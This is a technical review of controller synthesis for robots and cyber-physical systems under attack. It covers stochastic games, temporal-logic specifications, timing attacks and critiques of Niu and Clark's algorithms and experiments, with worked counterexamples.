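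### Hide or run

A game that *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits to Kumar and Shiau (1981) shows a more serious difficulty. In the usual version, a person hiding behind a bush wants to get home past an opponent who has one snowball. In the warehouse version, the robot waits in a side bay and must cross a junction to reach the depot, while the adversary has one device it can throw to knock a crossing robot into the stairwell. The robot decides whether to cross at the same time as the adversary decides whether to throw.

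| | Adversary waits | Adversary throws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hides | same situation again | robot wins |
| Robot runs | robot wins | robot loses |

Let $v$ be the current estimate of the robot's probability of success and $p$ the probability that it runs. The robot succeeds with probability $(1-p)v+p$ if the adversary waits and $1-p$ if the adversary throws. These are equal when $p=(1-v)/(2-v)$, which gives the new estimate $1/(2-v)$. Starting from 0, value iteration produces 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, after $k$ rounds, $k/(k+1)$.

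The limit is 1, which is the value of the game, but no policy attains it. If the robot ever runs with positive probability, the adversary can throw at that moment and may hit it, and if the robot never runs, the adversary can wait forever.

At $v=1$, the linear program's only solution is $p=0$. Hiding seems to be worth 1 against either action because the entry for "hide, wait" counts a success that the robot has not yet achieved. A robot that follows this policy hides forever and never wins against an adversary that keeps waiting. Niu and Clark tell the designer to read the optimal policy off the limiting values this way and state that the iteration converges to an equilibrium, but "hide or run" is a counterexample.

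Near-optimal policies do exist. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, work out what happens if the robot runs with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. Against an adversary that throws with probability $x$ at each step, it succeeds with probability

$$1-\frac{x\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+x(1-\varepsilon)}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

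The worst case is $x=1$, where the robot loses only if it runs on the first step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot is therefore guaranteed to win with probability at least 0.99. If the adversary only waits, the robot takes 100 steps on average to run.

This is why stopping early helps. The linear program in round $k$ returns $p=1/(k+1)$, and a robot that keeps using this probability succeeds with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, which equals the estimate for that round. After 99 rounds the policy guarantees a success probability of 0.99, while the policy at the limit guarantees 0.

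*Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* proves that every finite game of this kind has a stationary policy within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the value. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) shows that if an optimal policy exists, a stationary one does too. A policy extracted after finitely many rounds can still fail if ties are broken badly. In the example with the 0.5 route, the estimate is already 0.5 after one round, so waiting then looks as good as going, and a program that switches to waiting never reaches the target. The program can avoid this by keeping, at each state, the mixture from the last round that raised the state's value.

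### Knowing when to stop

Niu and Clark stop when no value changes by more than a threshold $\delta$ in one round, but the remaining error can be much larger than $\delta$. In hide or run with $\delta=0.001$, the iteration stops at 32/33 (about 0.970), an error of about thirty times the threshold. The conference paper also gives a rule that updates a value only if it would grow by more than a factor $1+\epsilon$, and claims that the result is within that factor of the limit. But with $\epsilon=0.01$, the rule stops hide or run at 10/11, about 9 per cent below the limit.

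Grobelna and colleagues give a stopping rule with a guarantee by computing an upper bound as well as the usual lower one. An upper bound that starts at 1 and applies the same update may never fall to the true value. In their version of hide or run, a runner who meets no snowball gets home, stays put, or slips and loses, with probability 1/3 each. The lower bound climbs through 0.25 and 0.36 towards the true value of 0.5, but the upper bound stays at 1 because the update always values hiding at no less than the current estimate. Their algorithm therefore lowers the upper bound inside each end component to what the controller can achieve by leaving it, and stops when the two bounds are within the required distance. They report that one earlier attempt at such a rule contained an irreparable mistake and that another failed to converge.

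Value iteration can take very long even with a sound stopping rule. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* proves that it may need a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. The paper's experiment runs strategy iteration, a related method that does at least as well per round, on a seven-position game whose value is 1. After 100 million rounds the estimate was 0.248. Between 10 million and 100 million rounds it rose by about $3\times10^{-10}$ per round on average, so almost any practical threshold on the change per round would have ended the run long before, with an answer close to 0.

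Niu and Clark describe their algorithm as polynomial-time, and the conference paper gives its complexity as $O(|S|^2|U_C||U_A|)$. That expression fits the work of setting up the matrix games for one round, but it omits the number of rounds needed. Many games converge quickly, as the drone examples did, but the designer can't count on this in advance.

### What stationary policies leave out

Niu and Clark consider only stationary policies and leave the general case to future work. This restriction lowers the probability of success that the controller can guarantee by at most an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ when the task is to reach a target once, but it can lower that probability to zero when the task is endless.

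Suppose the robot has to repeat the crossing forever, and the adversary gets a new device for each crossing. If the robot runs with the same probability $\varepsilon>0$ at every step, an adversary that always throws hits it with probability $\varepsilon$ on each crossing, and so eventually hits it with probability 1. If $\varepsilon=0$, the adversary waits and the robot never crosses. Every stationary policy therefore has a worst-case probability of 0 of crossing forever without being hit.

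Yet the value of this game is 1. The robot can run with probability 0.05 per step during the first crossing and halve that probability for each later crossing. The risks of failure add up to at most 0.1, so the robot completes all the crossings with probability at least 0.9. A smaller starting probability brings this guarantee as close to 1 as the designer wants. Lower probabilities also make the crossings slower. Against an adversary that only waits, the first crossing takes 20 steps on average and the tenth takes 10,240.

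*Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2022) uses an equivalent game to show that near-optimal policies may need infinite memory. Here the robot must keep an unbounded count of its crossings, which the finite automaton in the product cannot store. The paper's survey of earlier results shows that the memory needed depends heavily on the type of task.

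| Task | Is there always an optimal policy? | Memory for a near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | yes | none |
| Reach the depot once | no | none |
| Visit the depot infinitely often | no | sometimes infinite |
| Eventually stay at the depot forever | no | none |

In turn-based games these difficulties vanish, and deterministic stationary policies are optimal for all four tasks.

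Niu and Clark's two algorithms give different values for the repeated crossing. The conference version finds no winning state and returns 0, which is correct for stationary policies but an underestimate in general. The 2019 version permits only hiding and accepts the component because a path leads to the depot if the adversary throws. It therefore returns 1, which happens to be the true value, but the policy it produces is to hide forever.

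A more general solution comes from the theory of concurrent omega-regular games, which *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) draws on. De Alfaro and Henzinger extended these games from reaching a target to all omega-regular tasks. De Alfaro and Majumdar then showed how to compute the values with nested iterations, and Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger studied the problem's complexity. For "visit the depot infinitely often", the outer loop estimates the value of a visit to the depot, starting at 1. The inner loop runs ordinary value iteration from 0, using that estimate as the reward for reaching the depot, and its result becomes the next outer estimate.

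In the repeated crossing, the inner loop converges to 1, so the outer estimate stays at 1. In the blocked corridor, the inner value at cell 4 never rises above 0. The method gets both answers right without searching for components. It still does not remove the need for memory, so a designer who wants a finite controller may have to accept a lower guarantee than the value of the game.

### The drone experiments

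Niu and Clark test their method in simulation on a remotely controlled drone while an attacker adds false data to its commands. The drone moves over a grid of 400 cells according to $x(t+1)=x(t)+(u_C+u_A+\vartheta)\Delta t$. Each component of the command $u_C$ lies between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, each component of the attack $u_A$ lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, and the random disturbance $\vartheta$ stays within $0.05$ of zero. In the first study, the drone must deliver packages to three addresses in order, then return home and stay there, without ever touching an obstacle.

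Niu and Clark compare their policy with a baseline computed as if there were no adversary, using eight starting cells at the intersections of the map.

| Starting cell | Policy computed for an adversary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 13) | 0.8981 | 0.6146 |
| (8, 13) | 0.7126 | 0.5112 |
| (7, 8) and (13, 13) | 0.6684 | 0.3619 |
| (8, 8) and (14, 13) | 0.6028 | 0.3182 |
| (13, 8) | 0.5915 | 0.2878 |
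| (14, 8) | 0.4893 | 0.1701 |

The reported average improvement of 90.87 per cent is a mean of ratios, and a gain of 188 per cent in the cell with the lowest baseline pushes it up. The average probability of success rises from 0.37 to 0.65, so the drone still fails about one time in three with the better policy.

The max-min policy was certain to do at least as well as the baseline, because the comparison is made inside the estimated game and a max-min policy cannot do worse than another policy when each faces its worst adversary in the same game. The experiment does show how large the gap is. It would be more informative with a harder baseline, such as a robust policy that treats the attack as modelling error, and with results for flights without an attack.

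The conference paper's study is smaller. A wheeled robot on a floor of 25 regions must visit one corner infinitely often and avoid two unsafe regions. The policy computed for an adversary generally does better from the starting regions, and only the goal region has a probability of 1. A second drone study in the 2019 paper sets a patrol task and measures how often the drone violates its safety rule, which the next section covers.

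### Cost and abstraction error

On a laptop, estimating the transition probabilities for the delivery task took 890 seconds, building the product game took 80 seconds and computing the policy took 45 seconds. The product game had 2,000 states and 41,700 transitions, which implies five automaton states for each of the 400 cells. For the patrol task, the product game had 1,600 states and computing the policy took 36 seconds.

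These automata are small, but in the worst case a Rabin automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The number of grid cells is usually the bigger problem. With 20 intervals per dimension, two position coordinates give 400 cells, and adding heading and speed gives 160,000. Halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four. The simulation must also cover every pair of actions in every cell. With nine commands, nine attacks and 1,000 samples per pair, the 400-cell grid takes 32.4 million simulated steps.

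Niu and Clark do not bound the difference between the estimated game and the machine, and they treat the choice of regions as out of scope.

Part of the error comes from treating all positions in a cell alike. Suppose the robot stands still in a cell one metre wide beside the stairwell, and the attacker can push it 0.2 metres per step. Sampling positions evenly across the cell gives a 0.2 chance of falling in. If the robot is within 0.2 metres of the edge, the chance is 1, and an attacker who can see its position will wait until it is that close.

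Finite sampling adds another error, and endless tasks are especially sensitive to it. If a step has a 0.001 chance of ending in the stairwell, 1,000 samples of that step include no such fall with probability 0.37. The estimated game then has a closed component where the robot wins with probability 1. On the real floor, the robot repeats the step until it falls, so the true probability of winning is 0.

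More samples make such a miss less likely but cannot rule it out. A designer could instead put an interval around every estimated probability and solve the interval games that He and Parker study. To be safe, those intervals would have to cover the variation within each cell as well as the sampling error. If they allow even a small probability of leaving each component, the worst-case probability of satisfying the endless task is 0. Barrier certificates work directly with the dynamics, so they don't need the grid.

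## What can the controller do when the adversary is too strong for the task?

Suppose every trip to the depot passes the stairwell on its north or south side. On each trip, the adversary can push the robot in with probability 0.4 on the north side and 0.1 on the south side, and the robot can then climb out. Over an infinite run, the robot falls in with probability 1 on either side, so both routes have a worst-case satisfaction probability of 0. Driving straight down the stairs also scores 0. The max-min objective rates all three policies equally, although the south route is clearly the best.

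The designer then has to settle for less than the full specification, and the max-min objective doesn't determine which part to give up.

### Counting violations per round

Niu and Clark consider specifications of the form $\varphi_1 \wedge \psi$, where $\varphi_1$ is any LTL formula and $\psi$ requires some property to always hold. For the robot, $\varphi_1$ is $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{depot}$ and $\psi$ is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$. Their controller first maximises the worst-case probability of $\varphi_1$. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then minimises the expected number of violations of $\psi$ per cycle. A cycle is one completed round of the task, such as the trip from one depot visit to the next. The product game uses the automaton for $\varphi_1$ alone, so a fall no longer leads to a *trapped* state.

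Every step that starts in a state violating $\psi$ has a fixed positive cost $g(s)$, and every other step costs 0. A robot that spends three steps in the stairwell therefore commits three violations. Let $C_N$ be the total cost up to step $N$ and $I_N$ the number of cycles completed by then. The average cost per cycle, $J$, is the long-run upper limit of the expected ratio, given that the run satisfies $\varphi_1$:

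$$J = \limsup_{N}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,C_N / I_N \mid \varphi_1\,\big].$$

The formal definition ends a cycle at every visit to $\mathcal E$, which also denotes the set of all states in accepting components. Under a literal reading, almost every step inside an accepting component would complete a cycle. In their drone study, Niu and Clark instead end a cycle once the drone has visited its regions, which is the sensible reading.

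Policy iteration finds the controller by alternating two steps. The evaluation step fixes both sides' policies and computes the average cost $J$ and a number $h(s)$ for each state, which measures how much more costly it is to start there than elsewhere. When $J$ is the same from every state, Niu and Clark's equation for the pair rearranges to

$$h(s) = g(s) + \sum_{s'} P^{\mu\tau}(s,s')\,h(s') - J\,c(s),$$

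where $c(s)$ is the probability that the next step completes a cycle. The improvement step solves a small matrix game at each state to find the controller's mixture that makes the right-hand side as small as possible against the worst attack.

In the robot example, a safe trip is a single step from depot to depot. A fall costs 1 and adds one step, in which the robot climbs out and reaches the depot. Evaluating the north route first gives $J = 0.4$, with $h = 0$ at the depot and $h = 0.6$ in the stairwell. The right-hand side at the depot is 0 for the north route and $0.1\times0.6 - 0.4\times0.9 = -0.3$ for the south route, so the robot switches to the south route. Evaluating that route gives $J = 0.1$, and no further switch helps.

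Niu and Clark claim that the iteration always ends after finitely many rounds. They argue that no round makes the policy worse, which would be enough if there were finitely many policies. But there are infinitely many randomised policies, so the improvements could go on forever while getting smaller.

In their second drone study, the drone patrols three regions in a fixed order under the same attack as before, and each violation costs 20. The average cost is 23.90 with their policy and 40.52 with a baseline policy computed as if there were no adversary, or about 1.2 and 2.0 violations per cycle. This is a 41 per cent reduction, although the paper reports 28.67 per cent. Between iterations 2 and 6, the baseline had the lower cost, so stopping the computation early could have produced a worse controller than ignoring the adversary.

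The violations in this study are collisions with obstacles. A real drone might not survive the first collision, let alone 1.2 per round, so the measure suits violations from which the machine can recover. The measure also requires that the controller can still secure $\varphi_1$. In the corridor where the adversary cancels every command, the worst-case probability of reaching the depot infinitely often is 0. The formula for $J$ then conditions on an event that the adversary can prevent, so it does not solve the designer's original problem.

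### Giving up the least important task

A robot with several tasks can drop some of them. In *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks*, Niu, Fu and Clark (2018) give each task a reward and look for the policy with the highest expected total. They write the tasks in co-safe LTL, where a finite prefix of the run is enough to prove success, so a task can be "reach the depot once" but not "visit the depot infinitely often." The product game combines the model of the floor with one automaton per task, and the controller collects a task's reward when that automaton first accepts.

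Their simulated robot has four tasks in a university building, worth 50, 20, 20 and 10 points. The 50-point task requires the fullest tour of the laboratories and classroom, and each 20-point task requires visiting one laboratory and then the classroom. A policy that ignores the adversary attempts all four tasks, gets stuck at a laboratory where the adversary can block every exit, and completes only the 10-point task. A policy that accounts for the adversary avoids that laboratory and completes one 20-point task and the 10-point task, worth 30 points in total instead of 10.

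Even the baseline's 10 points may mean little. The task is "if in the first laboratory, then eventually visit the lounge", but the formula as printed applies only to the robot's starting position, so a robot that starts outside the first laboratory satisfies it without moving.

Rewards also don't produce a strict ranking of tasks. A policy that completes the 50-point task with probability 0.5 earns 25 points on average, which is less than the 30 points from two minor tasks. To give the main task strict priority, a designer has to first maximise the probability of completing it, and use the other rewards only to break ties.

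The 2018 paper also considers an adversary that observes the policy imperfectly. If the controller plays action $u_C$ with probability $\mu(s,u_C)$, the adversary estimates that probability as

$$\tilde\mu(s,u_C) = \frac{\alpha}{|U_C(s)|} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu(s,u_C).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the estimate is exact, and at $\alpha = 1$ the adversary assumes all actions are equally likely. In the simulation, the controller's expected reward rises as $\alpha$ increases.

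In a variant of the two-route game, the robot gains because the adversary overestimates how often it goes left. Suppose a jammed route always fails, while a clear one succeeds with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.3 on the right. Against an adversary that knows the policy, the robot should go left a quarter of the time, which guarantees a success probability of 0.225. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the adversary believes that the robot goes left at least 30 per cent of the time, so it always jams the left route. The robot can then always go right and succeed with probability 0.3. But if the adversary is better informed than the designer assumed, it jams the right route and the robot never succeeds.

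Finding the best policy against such an adversary is NP-hard in their formulation. The 2018 heuristic starts from several random policies and may miss the optimum. *Optimal Minimum Violation Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2021) adds an exact algorithm that finds the optimum with probability one but has no guaranteed rate of convergence. Its faster approximate algorithm returns an optimal policy only when the adversary fully observes the controller's strategy.

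### Repairing the assumptions

Sometimes the task fails because the environment does something that the designer had ruled out. Assume-guarantee specifications make these assumptions explicit. A widely used form is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1:

$$\Big(\theta_e \wedge \mathsf{G}\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_i \mathsf{GF}\,p_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta_s \wedge \mathsf{G}\rho_s \wedge \bigwedge_j \mathsf{GF}\,q_j\Big).$$

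The left side states assumptions about the environment, and the right side states the controller's guarantees. On each side, $\theta$ constrains the initial state, $\rho$ restricts each step, and the $\mathsf{GF}$ terms list events that must happen infinitely often. For the robot, the assumptions might be that nobody ever pushes it and that the fire door opens infinitely often. The guarantees might be that it never enters the stairwell and that it visits the depot infinitely often. Synthesis takes polynomial time in the size of the game, which avoids the doubly exponential complexity of synthesis for full LTL.

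An implication is true whenever its left side is false. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) notes that a single breach of the assumption therefore satisfies the whole formula, even if the guarantee also fails. After one push, the robot could sit in the stairwell forever without violating its specification.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the specification while the machine is running. When a monitor detects a breach, the system pauses the learning agent and a program weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. If the original guarantees are still achievable, the system computes a new shield, a component that blocks the agent's unsafe actions. Otherwise, a solver produces a strategy with which the environment could defeat the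 guarantees, and the program weakens them until they are achievable.

One of their tests uses a mine pump that must run after high water but stay off after methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When both occur, the two rules conflict, and the repaired specification requires pumping only if there is no methane. The table shows results in the changed environment, where rewards closer to zero are better.

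| Method | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0 |
| Agent with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 1.00 |
| Agent with the repairing shield | −765 | 1.00 |

Success here means satisfying the repaired rules, because no controller can satisfy the original ones when water and methane occur together. Two standard methods for training agents to respect constraints, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, succeed only 1 per cent of the time.

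The other test is the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Once a quarter of the oxygen is gone, the rest runs out twice as fast as the specification assumes. In the published example, the repair retains the oxygen rule but drops the requirement to keep rescuing divers at two depths. The repairing shield always preserves oxygen and scores 58.8 on average, compared with 75.6 for a shield built in advance from the repaired specification. With five training runs each and standard errors of 20.4 and 13.9, this difference is inconclusive. Shields based on the old oxygen rate almost always fail.

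These tests change the environment but don't include an adversary, and Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work. An adversary could cause damage the first time it violates an assumption, before any repair. It could also violate each new assumption in turn until the remaining specification guaranteed almost nothing. Pausing for a repair is safe for a robot on a level floor, but not for a drone in the air.

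No finite observation can disprove an assumption that an event will keep recurring. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, Georgescu and colleagues assume that methane stays away for two consecutive steps infinitely often. An adversary that keeps methane present forever would violate this assumption without ever triggering a repair. Even when the assumptions hold, the shield only keeps liveness achievable, so an agent may remain able to visit the depot but never do so.

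### Failing in proportion

*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) redefines implication so that a small violation of the assumption excuses only a small violation of the guarantee. Robust LTL has five truth values instead of two. The value of a formula $\mathsf{G}p$ is written as four bits that show, in order, whether $\mathsf{G}p$, $\mathsf{FG}p$, $\mathsf{GF}p$ and $\mathsf{F}p$ are true. If $p$ fails a few times and then holds forever, the value is 0111.

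An implication from an assumption to a guarantee is fully true if the guarantee's truth value is at least as high as the assumption's. For example, the assumption could be that nobody pushes the robot, and the guarantee could be that the robot stays out of the stairwell.

| How often someone pushes the robot | Value of the assumption | What the robot must still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1111 | Never be in the stairwell |
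| Finitely many times | 0111 | Eventually stay out for good |
| Infinitely often, with infinitely many steps free of pushes | 0011 | Be out infinitely often |
| On all but finitely many steps | 0001 | Be out at least once |
| On every step | 0000 | Nothing |

If the guarantee's value is lower than the assumption's, the implication takes the guarantee's value, which still shows how much of the guarantee the robot achieved. The designer doesn't have to supply weights or error measures, and synthesis still takes doubly exponential time, as for ordinary LTL. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the idea to statements such as "with probability at least 0.95, the guarantee always holds".

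The five values are coarse. One fall and a million falls both give 0111 if the robot eventually stays out of the stairwell. Robust LTL therefore rules out unlimited misbehaviour after a breach, but it gives the designer no way to keep the number of falls low.

### Surviving a limited number of disturbances

In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) count disturbances instead of violations. Their game graph has extra edges for moves that a disturbance can force in place of the controller's own. A strategy is $k$-resilient if it wins every run with fewer than $k$ disturbances, so 1-resilience guarantees a win only when no disturbance occurs.

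In the corridor with the depot at cell 0 and the stairwell at cell 5, suppose each disturbance moves the robot one cell towards the stairwell, regardless of the robot's command. At cell 4, one disturbance is fatal, so the resilience is 1. The resilience is 2 at cell 3 and 5 at the depot, so a robot starting at the depot can survive any four disturbances. If a gate closed off the stairwell, the robot could recover from any finite number of disturbances, but infinitely many could still keep it from the depot.

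The algorithm first assigns resilience 0 to the states from which the controller loses even without disturbances. If a disturbance edge leads from one state to another with resilience $r$, the first state has resilience at most $r+1$. The algorithm also lowers the resilience of states from which the controller can't avoid a risk later on. If the only way to the depot led through cell 4, even a robot far from the stairwell would have resilience 1, because it would have to pass through that cell to do its job. The algorithm calls an ordinary game solver repeatedly, and the number of calls grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

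Neider and colleagues assume that disturbances are rare accidents, but their definition covers every possible timing. The guarantee therefore also holds against an attacker who can cause only a limited number of disturbances, provided the extra edges include everything the attacker can do. The guarantee can be pessimistic because five pushes spread over a year count the same as five in a row, even though the robot would have time to recover between pushes in the first case.

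### When the permitted violation is the harmful one

A controller that allows a few violations may allow a serious one. Niu and Clark give every violation the same penalty, so brushing against a shelf counts as much as falling downstairs onto someone. The designer can instead make $g(s)$ larger in more dangerous states, and policy iteration works in the same way.

Even when violations are weighted by severity, the controller can still risk a serious violation to avoid minor ones. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 1,000 for a fall onto someone. A route with one scrape per round has an average penalty of 1 per round, while a route with one fall every 2,000 rounds averages 0.5, so the controller takes the second. It would take the first only if the designer set the penalty for a fall above 2,000, which requires knowing the probabilities in advance.

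The designer can use a hard constraint to keep the dangerous violation out of the trade-off. Since $\varphi_1$ can be any LTL formula, the designer can move the stairwell rule into it and leave only scrapes in $\psi$. Specification repair also requires a judgement about which violation is worse, and the formulas alone don't contain it. In the mine, weakening either rule would resolve the conflict, and Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule because they judge an explosion to be worse.

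If the adversary can force a fall on every route, making the stairwell rule a hard constraint returns the worst-case probability to 0 for every policy, so they all tie again. The designer can then keep the safety rule and drop the depot task. A robot parked where no attack can push it into the stairwell satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$ with probability 1 but does no work.

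## What changes when the task has deadlines?

An LTL task tolerates any finite delay, so the jammer described earlier, which fails to block each command with probability 0.2, cannot make the task fail. Suppose the depot is three cells away, the robot moves one cell per second, and it must arrive within ten seconds. At least three of its ten commands must get through, and the probability of this under constant jamming is 0.32. If the robot had to visit both the depot and a loading bay in every ten-second period, the worst-case satisfaction probability would be 0, because over an endless run the jammer eventually blocks ten commands in a row.

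Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property, such as "visit the depot infinitely often", into a safety property, such as "never go more than ten seconds without visiting the depot". The adversary can then violate the specification permanently with a single long delay, either by holding the robot back or by falsifying the clock that the robot plans with.

### Writing a deadline

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to LTL. The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}_I\,\varphi_2$ holds at time $t$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some time $t+k$, with $k$ in the interval $I$, and $\varphi_1$ holds until then. "Eventually" and "always" take intervals in the same way, so $\mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathit{depot}$ means that the robot is at the depot at some point in the next ten seconds. The warehouse task with a deadline is

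$$\varphi_{10} = \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathit{depot} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}.$$

The formula is true or false of a timed word, which is a sequence of time-stamped labels. The time stamps must increase without limit, so infinitely many events cannot occur in a finite time.

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without single-instant intervals, so every interval $[a,b]$ must have $a<b$. It allows $\mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}$ (within ten seconds) but not $\mathsf{F}_{[10,10]}$ (exactly ten seconds from now). If an alarm must sound exactly ten seconds after every push, a monitor might have to store an unlimited number of exact times, because any number of pushes can happen within ten seconds. If the alarm may instead sound between nine and eleven seconds after a push, one alarm satisfies the requirement for every push in a two-second window, so a fixed number of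 clocks is enough.

Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems to Satisfy Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives*, credit Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996) with proving that MITL is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether some timed word satisfies a given formula. This is impossible for MTL in general. When time advances only in whole steps, an automaton can count them, so restricting MTL to MITL is unnecessary.

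A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks. A transition can be restricted to times when a clock is within some limit, and it can reset clocks to zero. One clock $c$ is enough for $\varphi_{10}$. The automaton resets $c$ when the robot leaves the depot, accepts the next visit if $c \le 10$, and otherwise moves to a *failed* state that it never leaves. It also moves to *failed* if the robot enters the stairwell.

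Suppose the robot starts away from the depot at time 0, arrives at 7, leaves at 8, returns at 16, leaves at 17 and returns at 30. The clock reads 7, 8 and 13 on the three arrivals, so the third is too late. The automaton for the untimed task would accept this run if the robot kept returning.

### False time stamps

Niu and colleagues study an adversary that can tamper with both the actuators and the clock. In a timing attack, it interferes with the protocol that synchronises the controller's clock. The controller receives a correct measurement of the state at time $k$, but stamped with the time $k+\kappa$, where the adversary chooses the integer $\kappa$. The adversary sees the state and the correct time, and knows the controller's policy.

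Suppose the robot has ten seconds to reach the depot and can take a safe route in six seconds or a fast one past the stairwell in three. After six seconds, only the fast route will get it there on time. If false timestamps show that only two seconds have passed, the robot takes the safe route and arrives two seconds late. If they show too little time left for the safe route, the robot takes the fast one unnecessarily, and the adversary may be able to push it down the stairs.

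Niu and colleagues use a durational stochastic game, which separates the time that actually passes from the time stamps the controller receives. If time were instead part of the state and the adversary could change it, a false stamp would change how much time had actually passed. Besides the usual transition probabilities, the game has a function $T(\delta \mid s,u_C,u_A,s')$, which gives the probability that the move from $s$ to $s'$ takes $\delta$ time units. An actuator attack can change where the robot goes and how long it takes, while a timing attack changes only the time stamps the controller receives. The probabilities come from simulation, as in the untimed work, so the same abstraction errors apply.

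The product game combines this model with the timed automaton. Its states $(s,q,\mathbf v)$ contain a floor cell, an automaton state and the true clock values. The probability of a move that takes $\delta$ is

$$T(\delta\mid s,u_C,u_A,s')\;Pr(s'\mid s,u_C,u_A),$$

provided the automaton has a matching transition. For these probabilities to add up to 1, the automaton must have exactly one transition for every label and clock value. The automaton for $\varphi_{10}$ has this property because a missed deadline leads to *failed*. An automaton that simply had no transition after a missed deadline would lose that probability.

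The controller cannot read $\mathbf v$, so its policy is a finite-state controller, a small automaton whose memory holds an estimate of the true clock and a bit that records whether it has detected a timing attack. Stamps of 0, 1 and then 0.5 would reveal an attack at once, because time cannot run backwards. More generally, the controller can compare each stamp with its estimate and raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold. It uses a policy $\mu_0$ that takes the stamp into account until an alarm is raised, then switches to a policy $\mu_1$ that ignores the stamp and relies on the estimate. Niu and colleagues assume that a detection method is available and leave its design to future work.

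An adversary that keeps each timestamp just within the threshold never sets off the alarm. If the threshold is two seconds and the estimate is accurate, the robot can protect itself by aiming to arrive when the displayed clock reads eight seconds instead of ten.

Adding the controller's memory $y$ to the product gives the global game, with states $(s,q,\mathbf v,y)$. Before an alarm, the probability of a move is

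$$\sum_{\mathbf v''}\xi(\mathbf v''\mid\mathbf v)\;\mu_0(y',u_C\mid s,q,\mathbf v'',y)\;Pr\big((s',q',\mathbf v')\mid(s,q,\mathbf v),u_C,u_A\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the adversary's timing policy, which replaces the true clock $\mathbf v$ with the report $\mathbf v''$. The controller uses the report to choose a command $u_C$ and its next memory state $y'$, while the true clock advances to $\mathbf v'$. Value iteration then updates the probability of success at every global state, assuming the most harmful actuator and timing attacks.

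The printed update relies on information the controller doesn't have. Suppose the adversary reports four seconds both when the true time is two and when it is six. The controller cannot tell these situations apart, so it must use the same mixture of routes in both. But the algorithm optimises each global state separately, so it can choose the safe route in one and the fast route in the other. The calculation then misses the harm from false timestamps, and its result can overstate what a real controller guarantees. A correct algorithm would have to choose one policy for all states that look the same to the controller, which is a much harder problem.

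The algorithm also assigns the value 1 to every accepting state, although the theorem concerns reaching a component in which the controller can keep returning to accepting states. This makes no difference for a task such as "reach the depot once before the deadline" if the automaton stays in its accepting state. For $\varphi_{10}$, however, the algorithm would count a single on-time visit as success. The paper also repeats the claims that the value equation has a unique solution and that a small change per round means a small error. The "hide or run" example contradicts both.

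### The traffic-network study

Niu and colleagues test their method on a simulated network of four intersections. A control centre chooses which links get a green light, and an adversary can cancel the green light on a link or falsify the time. Traffic must fall to at most ten vehicles on one, two or three named links within five time units. The computed probabilities of success are 0.723 for one link, 0.371 for two and 0.333 for all three.

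By comparison, two fixed schedules have a success probability of 0 on the three-link task. One gives the links green lights periodically and the other always gives them green. Both fail because an adversary that knows the schedule can cancel every green light.

The comparison mostly shows the benefit of unpredictability. Each intersection offers a choice of links, and the adversary has to guess which one will be green, like the adversary at the two doors. A randomised controller without a clock estimate would be a better baseline for the timing defence. Large errors can also go undetected, because the alarm threshold is two time units and the task lasts only five.

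In a second study, two water tanks must reach levels of at least 0.3 and within 0.1 of each other before time 5. A policy that ignores the adversary succeeds without an attack but fails under one, while the finite-state controller reaches 0.33 and 0.30 in time. These are individual simulated runs, so they don't provide a success rate.

Computing the traffic controller took about 17 minutes on a laptop, over 10 of them for value iteration. Clock values and controller memory both multiply the number of states, so longer deadlines or finer clocks would quickly increase the computing time.

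### Measuring how nearly a task fails

MITL says only whether the robot met its deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies timed formulas to real-valued signals and can also say by how much. Its basic statements have the form $\mu(x)\ge 0$, where $\mu$ might be the distance from the robot to the edge of the stairwell. The robustness margin $\rho$ is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Its rules, as Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give them, are short:

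- For $\mu(x)\ge 0$, the margin is the value of $\mu(x)$, and negation reverses the sign.
- For "and", it is the smaller of the two margins.
- For $\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$, it is the smallest margin of $\varphi$ during the interval.
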